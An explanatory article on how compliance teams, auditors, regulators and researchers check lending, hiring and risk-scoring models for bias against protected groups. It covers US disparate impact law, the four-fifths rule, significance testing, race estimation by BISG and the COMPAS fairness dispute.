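# How human reviewers check deployed AI models for bias against protected groups

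## Who reviews deployed models, and what counts as discrimination

Banks, employers and other organisations use AI and statistical models to approve loans, rank job applicants and set prices. A fairness review is any human examination of whether such a model's outputs differ across groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Any difference that reviewers measure between the groups, in outcomes or in errors, is called a disparity. Whether a disparity amounts to discrimination is a separate and often difficult judgement.

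In a hypothetical case, a bank's compliance team receives a table of approvals by group for a credit-card model already in use. The model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The model does not use race, and the bank has no record of it, so the team has estimated it from surnames and addresses. The data scientists say that the inputs are ordinary, such as payment history and existing debt, and that the model predicts default better than the one it replaced. The team has to decide whether to flag the gap.

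Large US lenders routinely check their models for bias against protected groups. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a designated unit for this work. Many lenders first sort their models by risk. Models that decide approvals or prices get a full analysis, and those that affect customers less directly get a lighter review. Reviewers go through the model's inputs, and a former regulator described lenders keeping green, yellow and red lists of variables, with red for those that no modeller may use. For the riskiest models, reviewers also compare outcomes across groups.

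Beyond that point, reviewers' methods differ. One lawyer's bank compares the default rates a model predicts for each group with the groups' past default rates. If the model does not widen the old gap, the bank rates it low risk. A team using this method might pass the invented table. A team that divides one approval rate by the other would get 0.75, below the 0.8 that many reviewers treat as a warning line, and would probably flag it. Both teams could defend their decisions, because regulators have never told lenders which method to use.

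### The reviewers and what they can see

Compliance staff inside the firm usually have the most access. They can examine the model, its inputs, its decisions and some estimate of who belongs to which group, which many banks withhold from the people who build the models. But they don't have the final say. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the fair lending team acts as a legal adviser, and that an executive may decline its advice and accept the legal risk.

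Ethics or responsible-AI staff do comparable work at companies that fair lending law does not cover, including large technology firms. Some of these companies have no team for it. Where there is a team, its staff often have little or no data on the race or sex of the people affected, and they depend on persuading colleagues.

Independent auditors come from outside the firm they review, but that firm hires them. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the tool or in the employer's results, but this rule does not give the auditor access to the employer's data. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners working under the law and found that auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers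 and from the vendors who build the tools. The audit covers race, sex and their combinations, but not age or disability.

Financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) have the authority to inspect a lender's practices routinely, even when they don't suspect a problem, and to send examiners to its offices. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the main law on job discrimination, almost always waits for an individual to complain, and a rejected applicant rarely has any way of knowing how a model scored everyone else. A bank lawyer told Black and colleagues that regulators took up more of the bank's attention than lawsuits, "because we go through fair lending exams all the time." But fair lending law doesn't cover companies that sell credit scores without lending, and examinations are confidential, so the public learns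 little from them.

Researchers and journalists have the least access to the model. They can sometimes use public records, such as the loan-level mortgage data that lenders must publish under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975. They can also sometimes query a model themselves, using pairs of inputs that are identical except for a signal such as a name. For the credit-card model above, they would probably have neither option, and the bank would never release the approval table.

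Reviewers with more access therefore tend to be less independent. Those with the fullest data work for the firm, while the most independent reviewers often have to guess what happened inside it. Examiners are the main exception, where they exist and choose to investigate.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two theories under which the bank's model might be discriminatory. Disparate treatment means deciding about someone on the basis of a protected attribute. A model that used race or an obvious stand-in for it as an input would raise this problem, so compliance teams review the variables closely. Disparate impact, which employment guidelines call "adverse impact", means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another. It may be unlawful unless the firm can justify it. A disparate impact inquiry begins with evidence like the approval table, which is poor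 evidence of disparate treatment on its own.

The second theory entered US employment law with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for hiring or transfer into certain jobs that it had formerly given only to white workers. The requirements disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants, and a group of Black employees sued.

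The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not dispute that finding. The company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for undereducated employees' high school training. The Court still ruled unanimously for the employees. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them, and that good intent did not excuse requirements that acted as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and were unrelated to the ability to do the job.

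Duke Power lost because it lacked evidence that the diploma or the test predicted job performance. Nobody at the company had seriously studied the question, and a vice president testified only that the company judged the requirements would improve the workforce in general. Meanwhile, employees who had neither finished school nor taken the tests were doing the same work satisfactorily and winning promotions.

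Burger also wrote that Congress had not promised anyone a job regardless of qualifications, nor told employers to prefer the less qualified. An employer could keep a test that measured job performance well, even if groups passed it at different rates. The Court later narrowed the disparate impact doctrine in *Wards Cove* (1989), and Congress responded by writing it into the statute in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, according to EBSCO's reference entry *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*.

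Reviewers of models lean on this theory because they can measure a model's consequences. A model has no motive to uncover, and its builders may have acted in good faith.

### From a disparity to a violation

A disparate impact inquiry runs in three steps.

The first step is to show that a particular practice produces a disparity. The complainant must do this in a lawsuit, while at a bank the compliance team runs the calculations on the bank's own practices.

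The firm then has to justify the practice. An employer must show that the requirement is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must show that its practice "meets a legitimate business need." The CFPB has since removed disparate impact from its regulation under that Act, though courts have consistently read the Act itself to include it. Employers sometimes fail to justify a requirement. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) describes a 2021 case in which the EEOC, which Burrows then chaired, won relief for women whom a trucking company had turned away as drivers solely because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully.

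The last step is to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. If one exists and the firm refuses it, its justification for the original is no longer a defense. In a Title VII lawsuit, the complainant must propose the alternative, whereas bank examiners came to expect lenders to search for one themselves and document the search.

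For the credit-card model, the gap between 60% and 45% is large enough to satisfy the first step if the sample is a decent size. The bank has a good answer at the second step, since a credit model is meant to predict default. One engineer gave Black and colleagues a typical justification, saying that Black borrowers have lower credit scores on average because lenders have observed higher default rates among them. Even if that is true of this bank's customers, the third step is still unresolved. Data scientists can train thousands of versions of a model on the same data, and some may predict default nearly as well while approving more Black applicants. A bank that checks only whether its model widens the historical default gap hasn't looked for those alternatives.

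No regulator has set a number for "nearly." Some of the lenders that Black and colleagues heard about would accept a 1–2% loss in predictive performance, and others would accept none. A firm that accepts no loss can search as a formality and seldom have to change anything.

When a compliance officer flags the table, the bank must explain the disparity and, where examiners expect it, search for a less discriminatory alternative, but the officer has not accused the bank of breaking the law. Burrows likewise says that in hiring, only unjustified disparate impact is unlawful, and that an employer may use a truly job-related requirement when no less discriminatory alternative exists. The same framework applies to AI. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) was a technical assistance document on how existing rules apply to AI tools that select workers.

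### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

Courts and statutes were vague about how big a gap between groups must be before anyone has to explain it. In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted a common standard for employers, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 1978), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio of the two rates is called the impact ratio, and its 0.8 threshold comes from this four-fifths rule.

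A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a special recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual. If an employer keeps no records and has too few workers from the group in question, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. Under the guidelines, employers should also look into alternatives when they validate a test, and use the one with less adverse impact where two are "substantially equally valid".

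Under one provision, the agencies will not usually examine the parts of a selection process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. A model that screens résumés could therefore reject one group far more often without drawing the agencies' attention, if later interviews evened out the totals. But the provision reflects only the agencies' priorities and does not protect employers from lawsuits. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory test along the way.

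Groves and colleagues report that critics regard the four-fifths rule of thumb as an arbitrary bureaucratic compromise with no empirical basis. Local Law 144 doesn't include the threshold or require anyone to stop using a tool that scores below 0.8, but nine of the people they interviewed brought up 0.8 as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. Lenders calculate the same ratio, although the guidelines were written for employers and don't apply to credit-card models.

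In June 2026 the Justice Department, one of the four bodies that adopted the guidelines, concluded that they violate the Constitution by pressuring employers into racial discrimination. That opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

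Indirect discrimination in European law closely resembles disparate impact. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the measure has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. Other EU directives and British law use similar tests for other protected attributes. A firm will struggle to show that a practice is necessary if a less harmful one would achieve the same aim. Europe has no four-fifths rule, and courts decide case by case how much disadvantage is enough.

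Most of the published evidence on how people review deployed hiring and lending models comes from the United States. Lenders there have run fair lending programmes for decades, mortgage data are public, and New York City was the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Regulators in Australia and the Netherlands can also audit algorithms, but far less is known about what their reviewers find. The American figures need care when applied to European employers, whose reviewers have no 0.8 threshold to check against. A ratio of 0.85 would not reassure a European court in the way it might reassure a US compliance team.

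## How reviewers measure gaps in selection rates

The 0.75 in the credit-card example is 45% divided by 60%. Before dividing, reviewers have to decide which applicants to compare, and afterwards they have to check whether chance could explain a gap of that size. If nobody recorded the applicants' race, as at the bank, reviewers also have to estimate it, and the estimation method they choose can change the result from a pass to a flag.

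### From a list of applicants to an impact ratio

A reviewer starts with a list of applicants, each with a group and an outcome. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a small example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and an automated tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each by the higher rate gives an impact ratio of 1 for the men and 0.8 for the women, who are exactly on the four-fifths line. For any group *g*,

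$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{\max}}$$

where $s_g$ is the group's selection rate and $s_{\max}$ is the highest selection rate of any group.

With more than two groups, the impact ratio depends on the comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 70% of Asian applicants, 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.71 against the Asian rate and 0.83 against the white rate. The federal guidelines and New York's Local Law 144 both use the highest rate, which gives 0.71. But a widely used definition in computer science divides by the majority group's rate, as Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. A reviewer using that definition would get 0.83 and pass the tool under the four-fifths rule.

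A group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate cannot exceed 1. But 54% of the 116 New York bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison.

Reviewers also have to choose which outcome to count. If a fraud model blocks 2% of one group's card payments and 4% of another's, the second group's approval rate is 0.98 times the first's, which looks harmless, but its block rate is twice as high. The four-fifths rule compares rates of the favourable outcome, so it is a poor guide when nearly everyone gets that outcome.

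Reviewers also have to decide which applicants to include in the calculation. Watkins and colleagues give the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. A reviewer could compare them with the population of Brooklyn, where they serve, or of all New York City, where the applicants come from. Courts have rejected some claims because the comparison population was too broad, but have accepted general population figures in others. For a model, the natural choice is everyone it scored, though that leaves out people the employer discouraged from applying.

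Pooling several jobs can hide a gap. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends only men for jobs as doctors and only women for jobs as nurses, but could still select men and women at the same overall rate. The paper also analyzes the records of pymetrics, a vendor that scores job applicants on how they play online games. Across all its clients, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of those rates was 0.90, well above 0.8, but at some individual positions the ratio was below 0.8. The federal guidelines apply job by job, so the pooled figure alone doesn't show whether a system meets them.

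Reviewers need error rates to account for whether the rejected applicants would have repaid the loan or done the job well, because none of these choices accounts for it.

### Whether the gap could be luck

An impact ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. If 20 men and 20 women apply and a tool selects 10 men and 8 women, the ratio is 0.8. If the tool had selected one fewer woman, the ratio would have been 0.7. One applicant's result is too little evidence for a finding of bias, so reviewers also test for statistical significance by estimating how often a gap this large would appear by chance if the tool's true selection rates were equal.

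The usual tool is the pooled two-proportion z-test. The reviewer first pools the two groups and calculates one selection rate for everybody, $\hat p$, which is the total number selected divided by the total number of applicants. Then

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1}+\dfrac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two selection rates and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of applicants. The top of the fraction is the gap. The bottom is the typical size of gap that chance alone would produce, and it shrinks as the groups grow. By convention a gap is significant if *z* is at least 1.96 in either direction, which happens about 5% of the time when the true rates are equal.

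The ratio and the z-test can give opposite answers:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per group | 20 | 10,000 |
| Selected | 10 and 6 | 5,000 and 4,800 |
| Selection rates | 50% and 30% | 50% and 48% |
| Impact ratio | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| Pooled rate | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Typical chance gap | 0.155 | 0.0071 |
| z | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The small employer's ratio is far below four-fifths, but chance would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The large employer's ratio is close to 1, but chance would produce a gap of that size only about one time in 200.

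For the credit-card model, with approval rates of 60% and 45%, *z* depends on the number of applicants. It is 1.5 with 50 applicants in each group and about 4.7 with 500. The bank would need around 86 in each group for *z* to reach 1.96.

Sampling error matters even when the bank has every decision on file. The gap in those decisions is real, but a reviewer wants to know whether the model will keep producing it with next year's applicants, and a handful of past decisions is weak evidence about that.

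The z-test is unreliable with very small numbers because it relies on an approximation that works well only in larger groups. Fisher's exact test avoids this approximation by counting the possible ways of distributing the selections. For the small employer, it gives a probability of about one in three, compared with one in five from the z-test. Both tests lead to the same conclusion here, but Watkins and colleagues note that accepted tests occasionally give conflicting results, and that a court then has to choose between them based on the facts of the case.

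### Why reviewers ask for both

Testing for statistical significance alone would flag almost every large organisation. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, objects that nearly every job qualification or hiring process has a disparate impact on some group. Whether or not its legal conclusion is right, the statistics support this claim, because two groups rarely have exactly equal selection rates, and with enough applicants any difference becomes significant.

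The impact ratio alone would flag small employers more or less at random. So Bommasani and colleagues, following the usual reading of the federal standard, count a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and *z* reaches 1.96.

That is a sensible filter for deciding where to look, but it has two weaknesses. First, a small employer with a badly biased tool can pass it for years because too few people apply. Second, 0.8 is only one possible measure of practical importance. The large employer selected 200 fewer people from one group than it would have at equal rates, which matters in practice to the people who didn't get those jobs. The EEOC guidelines allow for this by counting some smaller gaps as adverse impact, but they set no number for practical significance.

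### Why the four-fifths rule is not the legal test

Many people who build and check models treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as the legal definition of disparate impact. Watkins and colleagues trace this mistake to a definition that computer scientists published in 2015, under which a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio is 0.8 or less. The 2015 definition omits the guidelines' references to enforcement agencies and employment, and it makes a low ratio proof of disparate impact, when under the guidelines it is only evidence.

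In court, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. According to Watkins and colleagues, judges give more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule because the tests are more consistent. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a review of the guidelines, quotes the legal scholar Elaine Shoben, who judged the four-fifths rule ill-conceived in the year it appeared.

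Software has spread the rule anyway. Six of the seven fairness toolkits that Watkins and colleagues surveyed in 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC." Another, Aequitas, passed models with ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, and applied the same range to ratios of false positive rates, which the guidelines don't cover. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then used the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit instead.

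The criticism is right about courts, but most reviews never end up in court. Watkins and colleagues deliberately left out how regulators use the rule. A compliance officer preparing for an examination, or an auditor whose client will ask about the 0.8 threshold, has good reason to calculate the ratio, but it would be wrong to tell the client that a ratio of 0.81 is legal.

A discrimination claim based on a disparity must tie it to a particular practice. In *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the workers showed that most cannery jobs went to nonwhite workers and most of the better jobs to white ones. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough because they didn't identify which hiring practice had caused the imbalance. Congress later overrode other parts of the decision but kept this requirement, and the Office of Legal Counsel now wants it applied strictly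 from the first filing in a lawsuit. Reviewers of a model can meet it more easily than the cannery workers could, because the model is one identifiable practice and they can calculate the gap at that step if the firm keeps the model's outputs.

The official standing of the 0.8 figure is also weakening. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, to rescind its interpretive guidelines. The EEOC says the change would not bind the other agencies that use the guidelines. It would also leave Title VII unchanged, and significance tests don't depend on the guidelines.

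### Gaps in scores

Many models give a score, and someone else later decides where to draw the line. Reviewers can then compare average scores using the standardized mean difference:

$$d = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the two groups' average scores, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the groups. Dividing by $\sigma$ lets reviewers compare a model that scores from 300 to 850 with one that scores from 0 to 1. If one group averages 680 and the other 650, with a standard deviation of 60 in each, *d* is 0.5. The guidelines set no threshold for *d*.

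The same difference in scores can produce different impact ratios, depending on the cut-off. Suppose both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and a lender that approves everyone above 590 approves 93% of the higher-scoring group and 84% of the other, for a ratio of 0.90. With the same scores, the ratio could be 0.72 at a cut-off of 650 and 0.42 at 740. A reviewer who tests a scoring model at one cut-off therefore learns little about the impact ratio for a customer who uses a different cut-off.

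Under Local Law 144, the auditor of a tool that scores applicants calculates the share of each group scoring above the median for the whole sample and uses those shares as selection rates. Because this in effect sets the cut-off at the median, an employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants could have a much larger gap than its audit reports. Readers would at least get some warning of this from the standardized mean difference.

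Two groups may have the same average score while one has far fewer people at the top, so a careful reviewer compares the groups' full score distributions, or the ratio of their selection rates at every cut-off in use.

### Testing many jobs and many groups

A reviewer who tests 100 jobs at the 1.96 cutoff should expect about five significant gaps even if the model treats everyone alike. With only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Comparing each group with the most-selected group produces more false alarms, because that group's selection rate is usually highest partly by chance, which widens the gap between it and every other group.

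The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% allowance by the number of tests. That prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more forgiving. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of no more than 5% of the gaps that the reviewer flags. For each job the reviewer calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a gap at least that large, and ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. The cut-off for the p-value at rank *k* is

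$$\frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

The reviewer finds the highest rank at which the p-value is within its cut-off, then flags that job and all those ranked before it.

Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20, and their cut-offs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one within its cut-off, so the reviewer flags the first three jobs. The reviewer would have flagged four jobs without a correction and one with the Bonferroni correction.

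Whether reviewers apply the correction can change how many positions they flag. Bommasani and colleagues could test 772 pymetrics positions for adverse impact on Black applicants. They flagged 136 (17.6%) before correction and about 82 (10.6%) after. For Hispanic applicants, the share fell from 6.1% to 0.8%, so nearly all of the original flags could have been due to chance.

They report the corrected figures as their main result but say the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC may investigate particular employers. That seems right. A researcher asking how common adverse impact is across a whole vendor needs the correction. For an employer with one job and one suspicious gap, it makes little sense for the result to depend on how many other employers the vendor has. But a compliance officer who tests 200 models and brings only the worst five to a meeting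 badly needs the correction.

### Small and intersectional groups

Discrimination against Black women may not show up in the figures for Black applicants or for women, so reviewers would like to test combinations of attributes. But the groups quickly become very small. If 1,000 people apply, of whom 10% are Black, 40% are women and 25% are over 50, and these attributes are unrelated, there will be about ten Black women over 50. One decision then changes that group's selection rate by ten percentage points.

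Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Even 30 is a small sample. If a reviewer compares a group of 30 with 1,000 applicants, half of whom get through, the z-test reaches 1.96 only when nine or fewer of the 30 get through, an impact ratio of 0.6 or lower. With ten or eleven, the ratio is still below four-fifths, but the reviewer can't rule out chance.

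Under Local Law 144, auditors may omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently omitted it for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. When people decline to state their race, the recorded groups become even smaller, and reviewers can only calculate bounds on the true ratio.

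Reviewers can get a larger sample by combining several years of decisions if the model hasn't changed. Merging small groups into a larger one also gives the test more power, but it can average away the disparity the reviewer was looking for. Often the accurate entry in the table is "too few to tell," which doesn't mean the model passed.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All of these calculations need to know who belongs to which group. US credit-card and car lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, although they may invite them to volunteer it for compliance checks, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. Regulators, and many banks, have therefore estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The method gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group:

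$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}$$

Here $P(r \mid s)$ is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to group *r*, and $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of that group's whole population that lives in area *g*. Both come from census tables. The denominator adds up the same product for every group, so the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose half the people with a certain surname belong to group A and half to group B. The applicant lives in a neighbourhood that holds 0.001% of group A's national population and 0.0005% of group B's. The surname favours neither group and the address favours A by two to one, so the probability of A is

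$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.001}{0.5 \times 0.001 + 0.5 \times 0.0005} = \frac{2}{3}$$

The applicant has a two-thirds chance of belonging to group A, even though most of the neighbours may belong to group B. If A has 40 million members nationally and B has 200 million, the neighbourhood has 400 residents from A and 1,000 from B. The applicant is still more likely to belong to A because half the people with the applicant's surname belong to A, which is far more than A's share of the population.

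For real names, the surname often affects the estimate more than the ZIP code does. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) gives a person with the surname Diaz an 81% probability of being Hispanic in one Santa Monica ZIP code and 78% in one in Lower Manhattan. The probability of being Asian or Pacific Islander rises from about 4% in the Santa Monica ZIP code to 10% in the Lower Manhattan one.

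The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within a racial group, which is sometimes false. For example, BISG treats an Asian person named Patel as just as likely to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood as an Asian person named Nguyen. The census tables are also flawed. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names, so BISG's errors tend to be strongly correlated with race.

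*STRATA* (2025), which proposes a competing model, reports a 15.1% error rate for BISG on Florida voter records. Even in a table covering thousands of people, errors at that rate can distort the measured gap, because they may fall mostly on people who were approved or mostly on people who were rejected.

### How the estimates distort the gap

Once every applicant has a probability of belonging to each group, reviewers can use thresholding or weighting. With thresholding, they give each person a single label if one probability is high enough, and drop everyone else. With weighting, they count each person toward every group in proportion to the probabilities, so someone with a two-thirds probability of belonging to group A counts as two thirds of an A applicant and one third of a B applicant.

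Chen and colleagues show how thresholding goes wrong with an invented town of two neighbourhoods, where the reviewer knows only addresses:

| Neighbourhood | Group A residents | Group B residents | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 70 | 30 | everyone |
| Low income | 30 | 70 | no one |

The lender approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B, so the actual gap is 40 percentage points. A reviewer who labels each neighbourhood by its majority counts all 100 high-income applicants as A and all 100 low-income applicants as B. The measured approval rates are then 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points, because the reviewer has counted the 30 approved B applicants as A and the 30 rejected A applicants as B.

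Weighting counts each high-income resident of this town as 0.7 of an A applicant and 0.3 of a B applicant, which gives the correct rates of 70% and 30%.

But weighting fails when the lender treats neighbours of different races differently. If the lender instead approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the high-income neighbourhood, and 30% of A and 20% of B in the low-income one, the true gap is 30 points, but the weighted method gives about 22. The reviewer can't tell neighbours apart by race, so averaging over the neighbourhood hides part of the difference between them. Chen and colleagues prove that this is the weighted method's only source of bias in large samples if the probabilities are right. This bias is a problem for a fairness review because the reviewer hopes to detect unequal outcomes among otherwise similar neighbours.

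Chen and colleagues tested which errors dominate in real data using about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded race. They hid the recorded race, estimated it from the census tract, and compared the resulting gaps with the true ones. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The error was smaller at a low threshold only because two opposite biases happened to offset each other, so lowering the threshold is not a reliable fix.

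The public mortgage file has no surnames, so this method was cruder than BISG. But *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) cites earlier studies in which full BISG also overstated disparities among mortgage applicants. It adds that such tests mix two kinds of error, since mortgage applicants differ from the general population in the census tables. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), however, warns that BISG-based methods often understate disparities. Both findings can hold because the direction of the error depends on how the reviewer turns probabilities into a gap and on how the lender treats neighbours.

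*STRATA* cites work by Greenwald and colleagues (2024) on small-business lending, in which errors in estimated race biased the measured approval gap by up to 43%. That error could make a true gap of 15 points look like about 9 or 21. For a lender that approves 60% of white applicants, the measured impact ratio would then be 0.86 or 0.64, on either side of the four-fifths (0.8) threshold.

Better statistical methods can help, but they require further assumptions. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* proposes a correction called BIRDiE, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and the other recorded attributes are known. This is plausible for a credit model that never receives the name, but less so if Vietnamese and Indian applicants, whom BISG puts in one category, have different incomes. No method avoids assumptions altogether. *A calibrated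 BISG* reports, citing earlier mathematical work, that estimates of race from proxies are generally not enough on their own to determine the true disparity.

The bank's compliance team should therefore say how it produced its approval rates of 60% and 45%. Judging by the mortgage data, the true gap is probably smaller than 15 points if the team used thresholding, and probably larger if it used weighting. Calculating both takes little work and gives a rough range, but the true gap may fall outside it. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, the lender favours group B within each neighbourhood but approves a smaller share of B applicants overall, because more of them live in the poorer neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but thresholding gives 46 and weighting gives 18.

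## Why fairness criteria conflict

Selection rates do not measure whether a model was right about the people it approved or refused. To check that, a reviewer has to find out what happened to those people afterwards and compare several error rates between groups. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, no realistic model can equalise all of these rates. Two competent reviewers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same model is fair.

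### One table of right and wrong predictions

Suppose a lender is testing a model that predicts which applicants will miss a payment within two years. During the test it lends to everyone, so it learns the outcome even for people it would normally refuse. These are the results for 1,000 applicants from group A:

| | Flagged as risky | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 300 | 200 | 500 |
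| Paid on time | 100 | 400 | 500 |

Statisticians call anyone who has the outcome being predicted a "positive", even when the outcome is bad. The positives here are the 500 people who missed a payment.

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people who missed a payment whom the model flagged, 300 out of 500, or 60%. The remaining 40% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who paid on time whom the model flagged, 100 out of 500, or 20%. In normal use, the lender would have refused these 100 people by mistake. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who missed a payment, 300 out of 400, or 75%.

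Each of the main fairness criteria requires some of these figures to match across groups. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate, so a lender that refuses 40% of group A would have to refuse 40% of every other group. The impact ratio measures how far a model is from demographic parity. Equalized odds requires the same TPR and the same FPR. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same probability of the outcome in every group. For a model that gives only a yes-or-no flag, this means that the rate of missed payments among flagged people is the same in every group, as is the rate among unflagged people. Predictive parity is weaker than calibration because it requires only the same PPV.

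### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these criteria was about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Its developer, Northpointe, calculated the scores from 137 questions. None asked about race, but one asked whether a parent had ever gone to jail, according to *Machine Bias*, an investigation published by the news organisation ProPublica in May 2016. ProPublica compared a young Black woman rated high risk with an older white man rated low risk. Two years later, she had no new charges, and he was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

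Two cases prove little, but the reporters also had data on thousands of defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people assessed before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of it. The results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants were:

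| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk COMPAS score. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of white defendants had low scores, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

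Northpointe replied that these error rates were the wrong test, and that COMPAS had similar predictive values for both groups. A judge who sees a score doesn't yet know what the defendant will do, so the judge needs the score to be equally reliable for everyone. ProPublica's figures support Northpointe on predictive values, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with higher scores were arrested again. Other researchers also found that the scores were well calibrated by race.

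Both sides were right about the numbers. ProPublica counted how many of the people with no new arrest had high scores, while Northpointe counted how many of the people with high scores had a new arrest.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had not applied their two-year cut-off properly to people with new arrests, so the dataset contained too many of them. Correcting this lowered the overall base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowered the predictive values. ProPublica's main finding still held because the false positive rates, which depend only on people without a new arrest, hardly changed.

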